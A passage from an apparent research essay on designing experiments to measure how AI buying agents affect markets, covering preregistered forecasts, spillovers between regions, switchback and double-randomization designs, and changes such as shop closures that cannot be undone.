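Researchers should record the incomes of sellers and workers who never deal with an agent, the prices that people without agents pay, and every business that opens or closes. They should also record when agents' models or a platform's fees change. To test whether agents change how large sellers' discounts affect small sellers, researchers could have large sellers offer small discounts at random times in regions with many agents and regions with none. If the discounts reduce small sellers' sales more in one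 kind of region than in the other, agents have probably changed how large and small sellers compete.

Early responses can mislead, so an experiment would ideally keep the same agents and rules for about five adjustment times. Where groups adjust slowly, new models will arrive long before then. A realistic plan would therefore set several measurement dates in advance, as Crépon and colleagues did at 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, and treat the result as the effect of a succession of models. The plan should also specify what to do if the market never settles. In the pilot for *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (2026), only 28–44% of simulated markets with fast-learning firms converged, and the study dropped markets with such firms from its main test. An experiment on a real release can't drop the fastest markets, but it can compare averages over a year.

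Before the first agents arrive, forecasters should register the direction, size, ranking and timing of the changes they expect. An independent registry should hold these forecasts, a "no change" forecast as a benchmark, and the method for calculating the effects. Egger and colleagues announced in advance that they would estimate a multiplier, but didn't fully specify how.

| Position | Forecast to register | Result that would count against it |
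|---|---|---|
| Rough knowledge of links can't give the direction of many net effects | Directions for 20 groups, using link strengths known only to within a factor of ten | At least 15 of the 20 directions are right |
| A few strong links decide most outcomes | A list of the strongest links and the directions they imply | Many of those directions are wrong, or groups with only weak links change just as much |
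| Totals are predictable when parts are not | The combined income of all sellers, and the income of each group | Percentage errors are as large for the total as for the groups |
| Agents change the links themselves | Results at shares of 75% and 100%, from a straight line through 0% and 50% | The line is accurate, and discounts have the same effect with and without agents |

Someone guessing at random would get at least 15 of 20 directions right only about 2% of the time. But if most groups rise or fall together, 20 results provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones, so forecasters would have to repeat the test in other economies. Measuring net effects accurately wouldn't refute the pessimists unless forecasters had correctly predicted those effects beforehand.

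### Markets that are too connected to separate

If agents in Lyon buy from a shop in Lille, they affect Lille's economy even if it has no agents of its own, so Lille is no longer a clean comparison. Egger and colleagues accounted for this kind of spillover by measuring how much money reached villages at different distances. For online trade, an experiment could instead use the share of each region's sales that goes to regions with agents. Neither method would detect an effect that reaches every region equally.

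Johari and Murthy mention several alternatives. A platform can split its users into isolated submarkets, but each user then has fewer trading partners. It can also run a switchback experiment, which turns the treatment on and off for the whole market. This works for effects that appear within hours, but not for slow indirect ones. If groups have an adjustment time of six months, only about 4% of a direct effect and less than 0.1% of a two-step indirect effect appear after one week with agents.

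Researchers can also randomize buyers and sellers at the same time, as *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes. They can then check whether buyers with agents spend less at sellers who don't accept agents. The method assumes that interference is local, meaning that a change in one buyer-seller pair's dealings affects only pairs with the same buyer or seller. A price that rises for everybody violates that assumption.

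When one price clears the whole market, comparing traders can't reveal a shift that they all share. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) addresses it by using the market's known rules. An analyst who knows exactly how an auction turns bids into prices can measure how AI agents change people's bids, then calculate the new price. This could work in a marketplace with published matching rules, but would be much harder where agents negotiate in private.

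### Changes that cannot be undone

A switchback experiment depends on the old market returning when the agents are turned off. Liang describes a simulated community of four competing species in which a similar reversal would fail. Raising one competition strength from 1.52 to 1.77 caused a collapse to two species in every run. One of the lost species could return only if the strength fell below about 1.58, although all four had coexisted at higher values. Similarly, a town that loses its small shops may not get them back when agent trade falls back to a level they once survived, because landlords have let the premises to others and customers have changed their habits.

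A phased release limits such damage if the highest shares go to a few small regions first and the plan states in advance what losses would stop the release. But small sellers in the invented market lose income before they gain, so a strict stopping rule could end a release that would eventually have helped them, and a loose one could let many close before it does. The government could pay these sellers to stay open through the early losses. It would also need to pay sellers in regions without agents, or researchers couldn't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the payments.
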